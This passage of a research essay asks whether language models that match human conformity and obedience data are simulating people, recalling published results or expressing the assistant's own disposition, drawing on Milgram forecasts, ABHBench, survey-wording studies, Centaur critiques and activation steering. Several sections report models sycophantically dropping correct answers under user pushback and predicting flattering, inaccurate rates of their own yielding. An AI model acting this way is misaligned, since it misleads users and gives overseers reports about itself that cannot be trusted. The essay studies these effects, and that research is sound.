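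The restraint may extend beyond the assistant's own acts, though. If the Assistant's traits also shape the characters a model writes, as the coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues suggested, the rates for narration and participation could match each other without resembling the human rate.

### What people expected of Milgram's subjects

The assumption about prediction is the weakest of the three. A conformity rate comes about only over many runs. A model can conform in 30% of its runs without storing that number anywhere, just as a speaker may say "well" a hundred times a day without knowing how often she says it.

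Milgram's surveys show how far people's predictions can be from people's behavior. For his 1963 paper, he described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology and asked them how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average, they expected 1.2 of the 100 to go to 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student expected three. In the experiment, 65% of participants went to 450 volts.

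He later asked psychiatrists similar questions about the version in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. They expected most subjects to stop by that point, about 4% to reach 300 volts, and about one in a thousand to reach the end. When the experiment was run, 25 of 40 subjects reached the end. Milgram also asked 110 people, including psychiatrists, students and other adults, how far they themselves would go. All of them expected to defy the experimenter at some point.

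These forecasters were human and had a full description, yet they were wrong by more than 60 percentage points. Being able to behave like a person evidently doesn't make someone able to predict what people will do. A perfect simulation of such people would therefore fail the test of matching rates, because it would obey about 65% of the time when it took part but predict about 1% when asked for a forecast.

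Who is supposed to be predicting thus matters as much as what is being predicted. An assistant answering as itself has read about Milgram's experiment and can report the 65% obedience rate. If it obeys at the same rate when it takes part, the two figures match because it knows the literature rather than because it resembles the people in the experiment. A model asked to predict as a Yale senior who has never heard of the result should give a very low figure if it simulates him well. But accounts of the experiment often include the failed forecasts, so a model could also give a low figure by recalling them.

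A scenario without a published result would avoid this problem. Nobody has measured how often people obey in the submerged driver scenario that Aher and colleagues invented, and running the experiment on people would be hard to justify. But asking people to forecast how often others would obey would harm nobody. Researchers could then check whether a model playing an uninformed forecaster underestimates obedience as much as people do.

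We can't correct human forecasts with a fixed adjustment either. Milgram's forecasters expected far too little obedience, whereas people forecasting the results of the American survey experiments expected effects that were too large.

### An android's decision and an observer's preference

If rewording a prompt can change a model's choice while the facts stay the same, then different rates in participation and narration don't need a deep explanation. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wording with scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids living among people.

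In the scene, an android is helping the police stop other androids that endanger humans. A robotics pioneer has information that could save lives, but he will reveal it only if the android shoots his household assistant, who is also an android. The model chooses whether to shoot. The first-person prompt opens with "You are an android, making decisions in a real situation." The third-person prompt describes an android in the same situation and asks the model which choice it prefers.

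The researchers compared the two prompts in seven models and five versions of the scene. Three versions added dialogue, images or both to the short text, and another replayed the decision from the game itself. Of the 35 comparisons, 13 showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. The models chose to shoot more often under the third-person prompt in five of these and less often in eight. The table shows how often four of the models chose to shoot, as a share of runs, with the first-person figure first.

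| Model | Text only | Text and dialogue | Text, images and dialogue | Replay of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1% → 91.5% | 6.8% → 23.7% | 4.2% → 8.5% | 0.0% → 2.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 77.1% → 24.6% | 27.1% → 94.1% | 30.5% → 44.1% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6% → 63.6% | 13.5% → 22.9% | 38.8% → 2.5% | 39.0% → 91.5% |
| o3 | 87.3% → 50.0% | 64.2% → 22.0% | 17.5% → 6.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

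The direction of the change varied between models, and in two of these four it also varied between versions of the scene. GLM-4.5V became much less willing to shoot as an observer when it read only the text, but much more willing when the prompt included dialogue. A general rule, such as models being bolder when they decide for someone else, can't explain both results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rarely or never chose to shoot in most versions, so their rates of shooting could not have fallen much.

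Li and colleagues ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates small preferences and so probably made some of the changes look larger. If Gemma's choice on the text-only scene depended on a single token, the rise from 38% to 92% would have been from about 46% to 67% at a temperature of 1. This conversion is rough because the models wrote out their reasons before choosing.

The test also changes two things at once. The third-person question is about what the model prefers, not what the android does, so the model is neither narrating nor predicting. An observer could prefer one option and expect the android to take the other. The first-person role is also that of an android, so there is no human subject for the model to simulate. The experiment does show that changing the form of a question can move a choice by 50 points or more without new facts about the situation. A gap of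 that size between narrated and direct obedience would therefore not be enough to reject simulation.

### Survey answers in the third person

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared models' answers under first- and third-person wording with human answers. They used ten questions from a 2020 American election survey, on subjects such as refugees, gun laws and health insurance. For each of three models, they created 5,441 simulated respondents, the same number as in the human sample, and gave each a race, age, gender, political party and other details.

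With the original questions, all three models chose socially approved answers more often than the real respondents did. The researchers then asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. They also reworded four questions more neutrally, but in a further comparison they tested the switch to the third person on its own.

They compared the simulated answers with the human ones in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the two distributions differ overall, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The desirability gap measures how much more the simulated answers lean towards the approved option than the human answers do. The table gives the averages over the nine questions that have an approved option, ignoring the sign of the gap.

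| Model | Divergence with original wording | Change in the third person | Gap with original wording | Change in the third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | −0.039 | 0.314 | −0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.141 | +0.028 | 0.178 | +0.029 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.078 | −0.017 | 0.198 | −0.043 |

Third-person wording removed about a fifth of the mismatch with human answers in the small Llama model and in GPT-4.1-mini. With only nine questions, three of the four improvements are distinguishable from zero, all except the one in divergence for GPT-4.1-mini. The larger Llama model moved slightly away from the human answers on average, though chance could explain that. On gay marriage, it already chose "favor" less often than real respondents, and the new wording pushed it further towards "oppose".

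Chapala and colleagues offer three explanations for the improvement and don't claim to have separated them:

- The model may be less inclined to treat the question as a test of itself, which would reduce flattering answers.
- It may be less sycophantic, since it no longer gives the user an opinion of its own.
- It may stop playing a persona and instead predict how a population would answer.

These explanations have different consequences for the simulation account. A good simulation could reproduce the effect of feeling tested, because people also give less flattering answers when a survey asks about somebody else. Sycophancy is part of the disposition account, and if it is the cause, the first-person answers came partly from the Assistant rather than from the respondent in the profile. If the model switched to prediction, then these models predict people better than they play them, which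 again contradicts the assumption that the two abilities go together.

Under the third explanation, prediction improves the match only if the model spreads its answers over the respondents in the right proportions. If 60% of the people with a certain profile want more spending on health insurance, a model that predicts each person's most likely answer will choose more spending for all of them, and the simulated population will be less varied than the real one. One could check whether the model gets the proportions right by asking it directly for the percentages and comparing them with the answers it gives one respondent at a time.

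The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so part of the improvement could be a political shift. This objection applies less to the questions on drug addiction and gender roles, where left and right differ only a little, but two questions are too few to show whether a political shift contributed.

In a study of emotions, third-person wording made models' ratings less like people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which 72 Americans and eight language models imagined themselves in everyday situations and rated them on 17 scales, such as pleasantness and effort. The models' ratings separated emotions more clearly. Using only the ratings, a statistical program could tell two emotions apart with 76% accuracy for people and 94% to 97% for models. When the prompts asked about someone else's reactions, the models' ratings varied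 even less within each emotion and differed more between emotions. The models also rated the same unpleasant situations as less unpleasant and less effortful for another person than for themselves.

Perhaps asking in the third person improves the match with human answers where the Assistant would otherwise hide an opinion, as on refugees, and worsens it where the match depends on varied answers, as in reactions to an insult. This is a guess from only two studies, which used different models. Both studies compare models' third-person answers with people's answers about themselves. People may also describe others in neater categories than they describe themselves, in which case the models' shift would resemble a human one.

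### Asking a model whether it would give in

If models could reliably predict their own behavior, researchers could ask a model how often it would conform instead of running the experiment. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether such predictions are accurate. It covered nine kinds of behavior and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without reasoning.

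One of their tests comes close to measuring conformity. A model answered exam questions, and a user then objected to its correct answers. The researchers recorded how often the model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject, and asked it to predict these rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects in which it gave in more often, even if all its predictions were too low.

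As a control, they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlations for the test of yielding and for all nine tests.

| Basis of the prediction | Yielding to a user | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Model's report about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Model's report about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.37 | 0.24 |
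| Model's report about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Measured behavior of the other models | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Its answers about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. The three largest models reported their own behavior no more accurately than the smaller ones, though the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

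The word "you" changed the level of the answers. On six tests in which a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. After seeing the exact questions, they still predicted rates nine points lower for themselves. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked from a description about one exam subject, it put the chance of yielding at 0% both for itself and for a capable assistant.

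This resembles the predictions of the 110 people who all expected to defy Milgram's experimenter. A model may have learned human overconfidence, or post-training may have taught it to describe itself favorably; the resemblance doesn't show which. Either way, an assistant's assurance that it would resist a mistaken group is poor evidence that it will.

The study has limited bearing on the argument from matching rates because it compares a model's behavior with the model's predictions about itself and other AI systems, not its predictions about people. A model could predict the behavior of AI assistants poorly and still predict that of students in a classroom well, since far more text describes students. The study does show that a model's choices can be influenced by a tendency that the model can't report when asked.

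### A minimal experiment

A fair comparison would keep the facts, length and answer format the same and change only the task. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a useful precedent in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*. They wrote scenes about what to tell someone whose cake or poem wasn't very good, put each scene in the third, first and second person, and offered the same eight possible remarks every time. Their main comparisons average over the three versions because they were studying honesty and kindness, not the effect of perspective.

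For Asch's experiment, all prompts could share this text: "Eight volunteers are comparing lines. The standard line is 8 centimeters long. Line A is 5 centimeters long, line B is 8 and line C is 10. Volunteers 1 to 7 have each said C. Volunteer 8 is next." The last part would then differ:

- Participation: "You are volunteer 8. Do you say C?"
- Narration: "Robin is volunteer 8. Does Robin say C?"
- Prediction: "Imagine 100 people as volunteer 8. Do more than 40 say C?"

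Every prompt requires a "yes" or "no" answer. Half of the prompts should be about B instead, in case the model tends to answer "yes". In the prediction task, the number would vary from 5 to 95, and the model's estimate would be the point at which its answer changes from "yes" to "no". A control in which the seven others choose B would show how often the model errs without pressure.

The short format removes most of the storytelling from narration, but a model that estimates that 35% of people say C may always answer "no" for Robin, because "no" is more likely. Varying the length of line C would reveal this. As line C gets closer in length to the correct line, a model that always gives the more likely answer should switch abruptly from "no" to "yes" once its estimate passes 50%, while a model that simulates different people should answer "yes" gradually more often.

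The accounts predict different patterns:

| Account | Participation and narration | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Similar rates, close to the human one | May be wrong, as human forecasts are |
| Recall | The published result in both, as long as the task is familiar | The published rate, as long as the task is familiar |
| Instruction | Whatever the last sentence seems to ask for | Pulled towards the number in the question |
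| Information | Yielding when the model is unsure, and for Robin when the answers would persuade Robin | No fixed relation to the other two |
| Disposition | Different rates, unless the assistant happens to yield as often as Robin | May match narration but not participation |
| Continuation | No yielding from this source in a single trial | No effect |

Simulation and recall both predict similar rates whether the model takes part or narrates, so the experiment would also need a version with invented symbols, like Bose's. To test continuation, it would need earlier trials in which volunteer 8 had already agreed with the group. These should raise the rate for both "you" and Robin.

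Running the same prompts on a model before and after post-training would make a difference between the two rates easier to interpret. If the pre-trained model yields equally often as "you" and as Robin, and the post-trained assistant yields less often only as "you", then post-training has made the assistant itself yield less without changing how it predicts people will behave. If the rates already differ before post-training, the wording is the more likely cause.

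Both the participation and the narration prompts could also describe volunteer 8, as "a retired teacher" in one version and "an AI model" in another. On the simulation account, this description should matter more than whether the prompt uses "you" or "Robin". On the disposition account, the assistant should keep its own rate when addressed as "you", even if the prompt calls it a retired teacher, and the rate for a narrated AI model may be closer to that than the rate for a narrated teacher.

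A single scene won't be enough, however closely the prompts match, because GLM-4.5V's response to third-person wording reversed when the researchers added dialogue to the same decision. The experiment would need dozens of scenes, with the average difference across them as the result.

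## What a match with human data can show about mechanism

Even dozens of well-matched scenes would give researchers only a model's answers, and they would still have to infer how it produced them. The usual argument from answers to simulation has two premises:

- The model's results match people's.
- Such a match is unlikely unless the model simulates people.

A match with human data makes simulation more probable if simulation would probably produce that match and other mechanisms rarely would. Similarly, a rash that rarely occurs without measles makes measles a more probable diagnosis.

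For conformity and obedience, however, a model could plausibly match human data without simulating subjects. It could recall the published rate. If it treats other people's answers as evidence, its conformity would level off as the group gets larger, as Asch found in people. If post-training has made it agreeable, it will yield at some rate, and human rates vary so much between experiments that its rate may match one of them by chance.

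Loose comparisons make matches by chance more common. Suppose a model's obedience rate had nothing to do with people and was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. A sample of 100 simulated subjects would still be statistically indistinguishable from Milgram's about a third of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose simulation, recall and disposition are the only candidate accounts, and each starts with a probability of one third. To update after an experiment, we multiply each probability by the likelihood of the result under that account, then divide by the sum of the three products. Each cell in the table gives an invented likelihood, followed by the account's probability after the result.

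| Result | Simulation | Recall | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate on the textbook task | 0.7 → 0.33 | 0.7 → 0.33 | 0.7 → 0.33 |
| Human rate in a novel, unnamed scenario | 0.7 → 0.47 | 0.1 → 0.07 | 0.7 → 0.47 |
| Equal rates in participation and narration | 0.7 → 0.72 | 0.5 → 0.07 | 0.2 → 0.21 |

The match on the textbook task changes nothing, because all three accounts predict it equally well.

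The novel scenario nearly eliminates recall as an explanation, because there is no published result to reproduce. The probability of simulation rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.47, but the probability of disposition rises to the same value. An assistant that happened to yield at the human rate on the textbook task could easily do the same on a new one. This test also needs human results for the new scenario, and Aher's submerged driver scenario has none.

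Equal rates in participation and narration separate the two remaining candidates, because an assistant's own tendency needn't match that of a character it writes about. Simulation then has a probability of

(0.47 × 0.7) / (0.47 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.2) ≈ 0.72

If the rates had differed, the likelihoods would have been 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and disposition would have come out ahead, at 0.68.

The 0.72 depends heavily on the assumptions, including which accounts are compared. If the Assistant's traits carry over to the characters it writes, equal rates are also likely under the disposition account. Raising that likelihood from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the final probability of simulation to 0.51. A fourth account is that a model continues the whole story the way such stories usually go, without inferring anything about the volunteer. If this account has the same prior probability as the others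 and predicts both informative results as well as simulation does, the two each end at 0.42, and further matches that both predict equally well can't separate them.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Cognitive scientists have debated a similar inference on a much larger scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, mostly on learning, memory and decision-making. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text and trained the model to predict only the person's choices, not the instructions or other text.

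The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

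It also did well on experiments outside its training data. One replaced the spaceships of a familiar treasure hunt with magic carpets, one added a third option to a gambling task, and one tested logical reasoning, which the training data didn't cover.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they treat its success at replicating human behavior as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of human thought. The argument about conformity is similar, but Centaur was trained directly to match human choices, so one would expect a good fit whether or not it works like a mind.

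Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, and Centaur specifies none. They call it a path towards a model of behavior without cognition. They also point out that real theories rule out some patterns of behavior. No serious theory allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict such data too. If so, Centaur's fit to human data is weak evidence that it works as people do, because the same method would have fitted a very different mind.

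Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on nonhuman behavior, by having it guess players' moves in economic games in place of the human participants. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about an artificial agent. This shows that the trained model's predictions are biased toward human behavior, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the model would have learned from other data.

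Orr and colleagues also note that Centaur and the human participants did not do quite the same task. Participants often saw pictures or worked under time pressure, whereas Centaur read a description, and nobody has given people that description. The same problem arises with Asch's experiment when a model reads that a line is 8 centimeters long, because Asch's participants looked at the lines.

### Does Centaur pay attention to the task?

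Another criticism is that Centaur predicts choices from their sequence alone. People often repeat or alternate their answers, so a model could predict them fairly well without understanding the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the prompt contained no task.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people's choices best. In one condition, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". A simulated participant who followed instructions would have answered "J" every time and fitted the real data badly. Centaur still predicted the real choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When the prompt contained only the earlier choices, it beat those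 models on two tasks. But it did best with the original prompt, so the rest of the text also affected its predictions.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the criticism more broadly. They trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data, then removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

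*R* = (ln *k* − score after removal) / (ln *k* − score with the full prompt)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score of a model that gives each option the same probability. An *R* of 1 means removing the text made no difference, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing. The averages below come from eight of the models.

| What the prompt contained | *R* |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
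| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases in place of what participants saw and the feedback they got | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Replacing what participants had seen and been told accounts for about three-quarters of the total loss, so the models relied heavily on that content. Oh and Gobet conclude that earlier choices alone can't explain the fit, although those choices did explain it in the two tasks they repeated from Xie and Zhu's study.

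The negative values complicate this somewhat, because a model without useful information could still score zero by treating all the options as equally likely. A model that scores below zero must be putting too much probability on wrong ones. The altered prompts were unlike anything in the training data, which may explain some of the loss. Oh and Gobet also tested smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself. Even so, their results are good evidence against the claim that such models only extend a sequence of choices. The results don't make Centaur a theory of the mind, and Oh and Gobet explicitly reject that interpretation.

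### Predicting the next choice or making all of them

In most of these tests, the model predicted a real person's next choice with that person's earlier choices in its input, which can make a very poor simulation look good. If someone plays one slot machine for 55 rounds and then another for 45, the rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but a simulation that generated its own choices by this rule would never switch machines.

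Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur make every choice itself. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur had predicted the choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs never adapted. A standard learning formula, not people, generated the choices it predicted, so this is only an indirect comparison with human behavior.

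In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur kept applying old rules and lost track of correct ones far more often than people did. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't show this effect, although it had trained on the task.

Binz and colleagues had reported results from the same horizon task that suggested the opposite. When Centaur played alone, it earned 54.12 points on average, compared with 52.78 for people, and it explored about as much as they did. The two teams used different statistics, and Centaur could match people's average earnings even if it failed to adjust to the number of choices left. The teams' conclusions about exploration are harder to reconcile.

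A model that reads 11 answers from a subject in Asch's conformity experiments can guess the twelfth by extending the pattern, so a correct guess doesn't show that the model behaves like that subject. Showing that would require the model to give all 12 answers itself.

Critics also tested Centaur for human limitations. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Centaur recalled too many digits and responded at superhuman speed, according to a news report in Science (2025). Yet its uncertainty about a choice predicted people's response times better than Llama or the psychologists' models did. A model can thus predict which decisions take people longer and still give reaction times that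 no person could achieve.

### Which matches exclude the most

Matches differ in how many rival explanations they leave standing. The table runs from the least informative kind to the most.

| Kind of match | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| One headline rate | Any of the six accounts, or luck |
| Changes across conditions | Recall of a well-known pattern, or treating answers as evidence |
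| Differences between individuals | Continuation, if each run extends its own first answers |
| Typical errors and links between judgments | Training on human answers to similar questions |
| Results of unpublished experiments | General knowledge of what influences people |

When only four averages are compared, a model's ratings can easily correlate highly with people's even if the model misses an important difference between conditions. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models to rate the character of a doctor who had either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Across the four versions, the models' average ratings correlated with those of 125 people at 0.90 to 0.95. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the silent doctor and the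 one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

The study's more informative result is that the models reached a similar verdict to people about the doctor's character but viewed the doctor's motives differently. Reporting the fraud didn't change how strongly people thought the doctor wanted to help others, but it raised the models' ratings of this motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also saw a doctor who reported the fraud as more hostile towards colleagues, while the models showed little or no such change. These ratings don't show how either people or models formed the verdict.

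Researchers could make the same comparison after an Asch trial by asking people and models how sure they were, how awkward they felt and whether they thought the group was right. If a model yielded as often as people did but never reported awkwardness, there would be reason to doubt that it was simulating people who yielded to avoid disapproval.

Many models could produce the right average without reproducing the differences between individuals, so those differences are informative. Nearly a quarter of Asch's subjects never yielded, about 58 times the share expected if every subject had yielded at random at the same average rate. But a language model could also produce runs without any yielding by continuing the pattern of its earlier answers, since one that resists at first may keep resisting. Giving each run a second, different task would help distinguish this from simulating a stubborn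 person, who should still be stubborn on the new task.

In their later study of post-training, Binz and colleagues found that giving models details about a participant barely changed how well they predicted that person's responses. Adding age, nationality, education and other information, where available, changed the models' performance by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. It didn't help even in experiments on development, where age matters. The prompts also contained the person's earlier responses, which may already have given the models more information than the added details could. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a short biography makes a model simulate that person.

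Humanlike errors are good evidence that a model is simulating human subjects if the model can produce the right answer and nothing else would explain the errors. They are weaker evidence for a model like Centaur, which was trained on millions of human choices, including mistakes.

New experiments are the hardest test of a model. Eight of Oh and Gobet's models scored almost the same, between 0.509 and 0.537, on participants from experiments in the training data. On 18 experiments from outside that collection, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of all 14 models did better on those experiments than an ordinary Qwen model that had never trained on human choices. How well the models matched people in familiar experiments was therefore a poor guide to how they would perform elsewhere.

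Testing a model on unpublished experiments also rules out recall of their results. GPT-4 predicted such results in the archive of American survey experiments, at least for the ranking of effects. But someone who has read widely about persuasion could also rank messages by how well they work, without imagining any particular respondent. Success on unpublished experiments is therefore most convincing as evidence of simulation when the model also reproduces the spread of people's answers and their typical mistakes.

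### Looking inside the model

Internal evidence could separate accounts that predict the same answers. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to a trait. A simple method is to have the model answer the same questions in two ways, such as rudely and politely, and subtract the averages:

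*v* = average activation (rude) − average activation (polite)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations, known as steering, then tests whether that direction makes its answers ruder.

Li and colleagues cite two studies that link the character a model expresses to such directions, by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors and by Lu and colleagues on what they call the Assistant axis. Li and colleagues find a direction by comparing contrasting answers to the same question, then permanently change the model by training it so that a prompt for the unwanted character no longer moves its activations in that direction. They report that this suppressed five characters, including a sycophantic one, in six models, but moderately reduced the models' general ability. Changing what happens inside a model can therefore change which character it can play.

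Finding a participant's traits in a model's activations doesn't show that a simulated participant causes conformity. Suppose researchers train a small program to tell from the activations whether an Asch prompt describes a timid or a stubborn volunteer, and the program is always right. This shows that the activations contain information about the description, just as they probably contain information about whether the volunteers were sitting in a classroom or a gym. The word "timid" could leave a trace in the activations without affecting which line the model chooses.

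This caution applies to the activity that Bito and colleagues recorded when a ballot was public, and to a comparison between Centaur and the human brain. After Centaur was trained on human choices, its activations predicted brain scans of people doing a decision task better than they had before. Orr and colleagues consider the claims about this match a serious overreach. Even a close match would not show whether the shared activity produces the choice in either the model or the brain.

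To test whether a representation causes conformity, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the model's answers. They could use stories unrelated to conformity to look for a direction that separates ordinary human characters from the Assistant, then remove that direction while the model answers Asch's questions in a setting where it normally conforms. If the simulation account is right, conformity should fall to the Assistant's own rate. If the disposition account is right, removing a direction for sycophancy should have a larger effect.

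The direction for human characters might also contain a general tendency to agree. If so, adding the direction would raise conformity in every version of the experiment. A simulated participant should instead conform often when the group is unanimous and rarely when one ally gives the right answer, as Asch's subjects did.

Such experiments need controls, because an edit that damages a model can also stop it from conforming. When Li and colleagues used existing methods to remove impoliteness from Llama 3.1 8B, two of the methods scored 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100 for removal but left the quality of the model's replies at about 1 out of 100. In an Asch experiment, researchers should check that the edited model can still compare lines, and that removing a random direction of the same size doesn't have the same effect. They should also test several models, because Abdelnabi and Salem found that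 weakening test awareness had opposite effects on compliance in two of the models they tested.

### Prediction without a settled mechanism

Many uses of simulated participants don't depend on how the simulation works. Namazova and colleagues compare simulated participants to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins without modeling how they fold. They would accept a simulator whose workings nobody understands if it behaved enough like people when making its own choices, and they criticize Centaur because it doesn't.

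Oh and Gobet also think a trained model can help psychologists improve their theories. If a theory scores 0.56 on a set of choices and the model scores 0.44, where lower is better, people's behavior contains regularities that the theory misses. Psychologists can then look for the choices where the gap is largest to find where the theory needs improvement. The model is useful for this even if it offers no theory of its own, though Oh and Gobet would trust it only for the kinds of experiment in its training data.

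Researchers can also use a simulation to develop a theory, then test it on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories derived from Centaur's simulated choices can hold for humans. The conditions were favorable because the task closely resembled ones in Centaur's training data, each trial was independent of the others, and participants got no feedback on their choices. The paper recommends turning to human participants as a task becomes less like the training data.

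An experiment on group pressure would usually lack these advantages, because other people's answers and the subject's own earlier answers are part of the situation. Suppose a model matches people on Asch's line-judging task, and a researcher wants to know how people would respond to a new kind of pressure that would be unethical to test. If the model was recalling Asch, its answer is of little use. If it was simulating his subjects, the answer may be informative, and if it was only being agreeable, any further match would be luck. With no human data to check the answer against, the researcher needs to know which of these the model was doing to decide how far to trust it.
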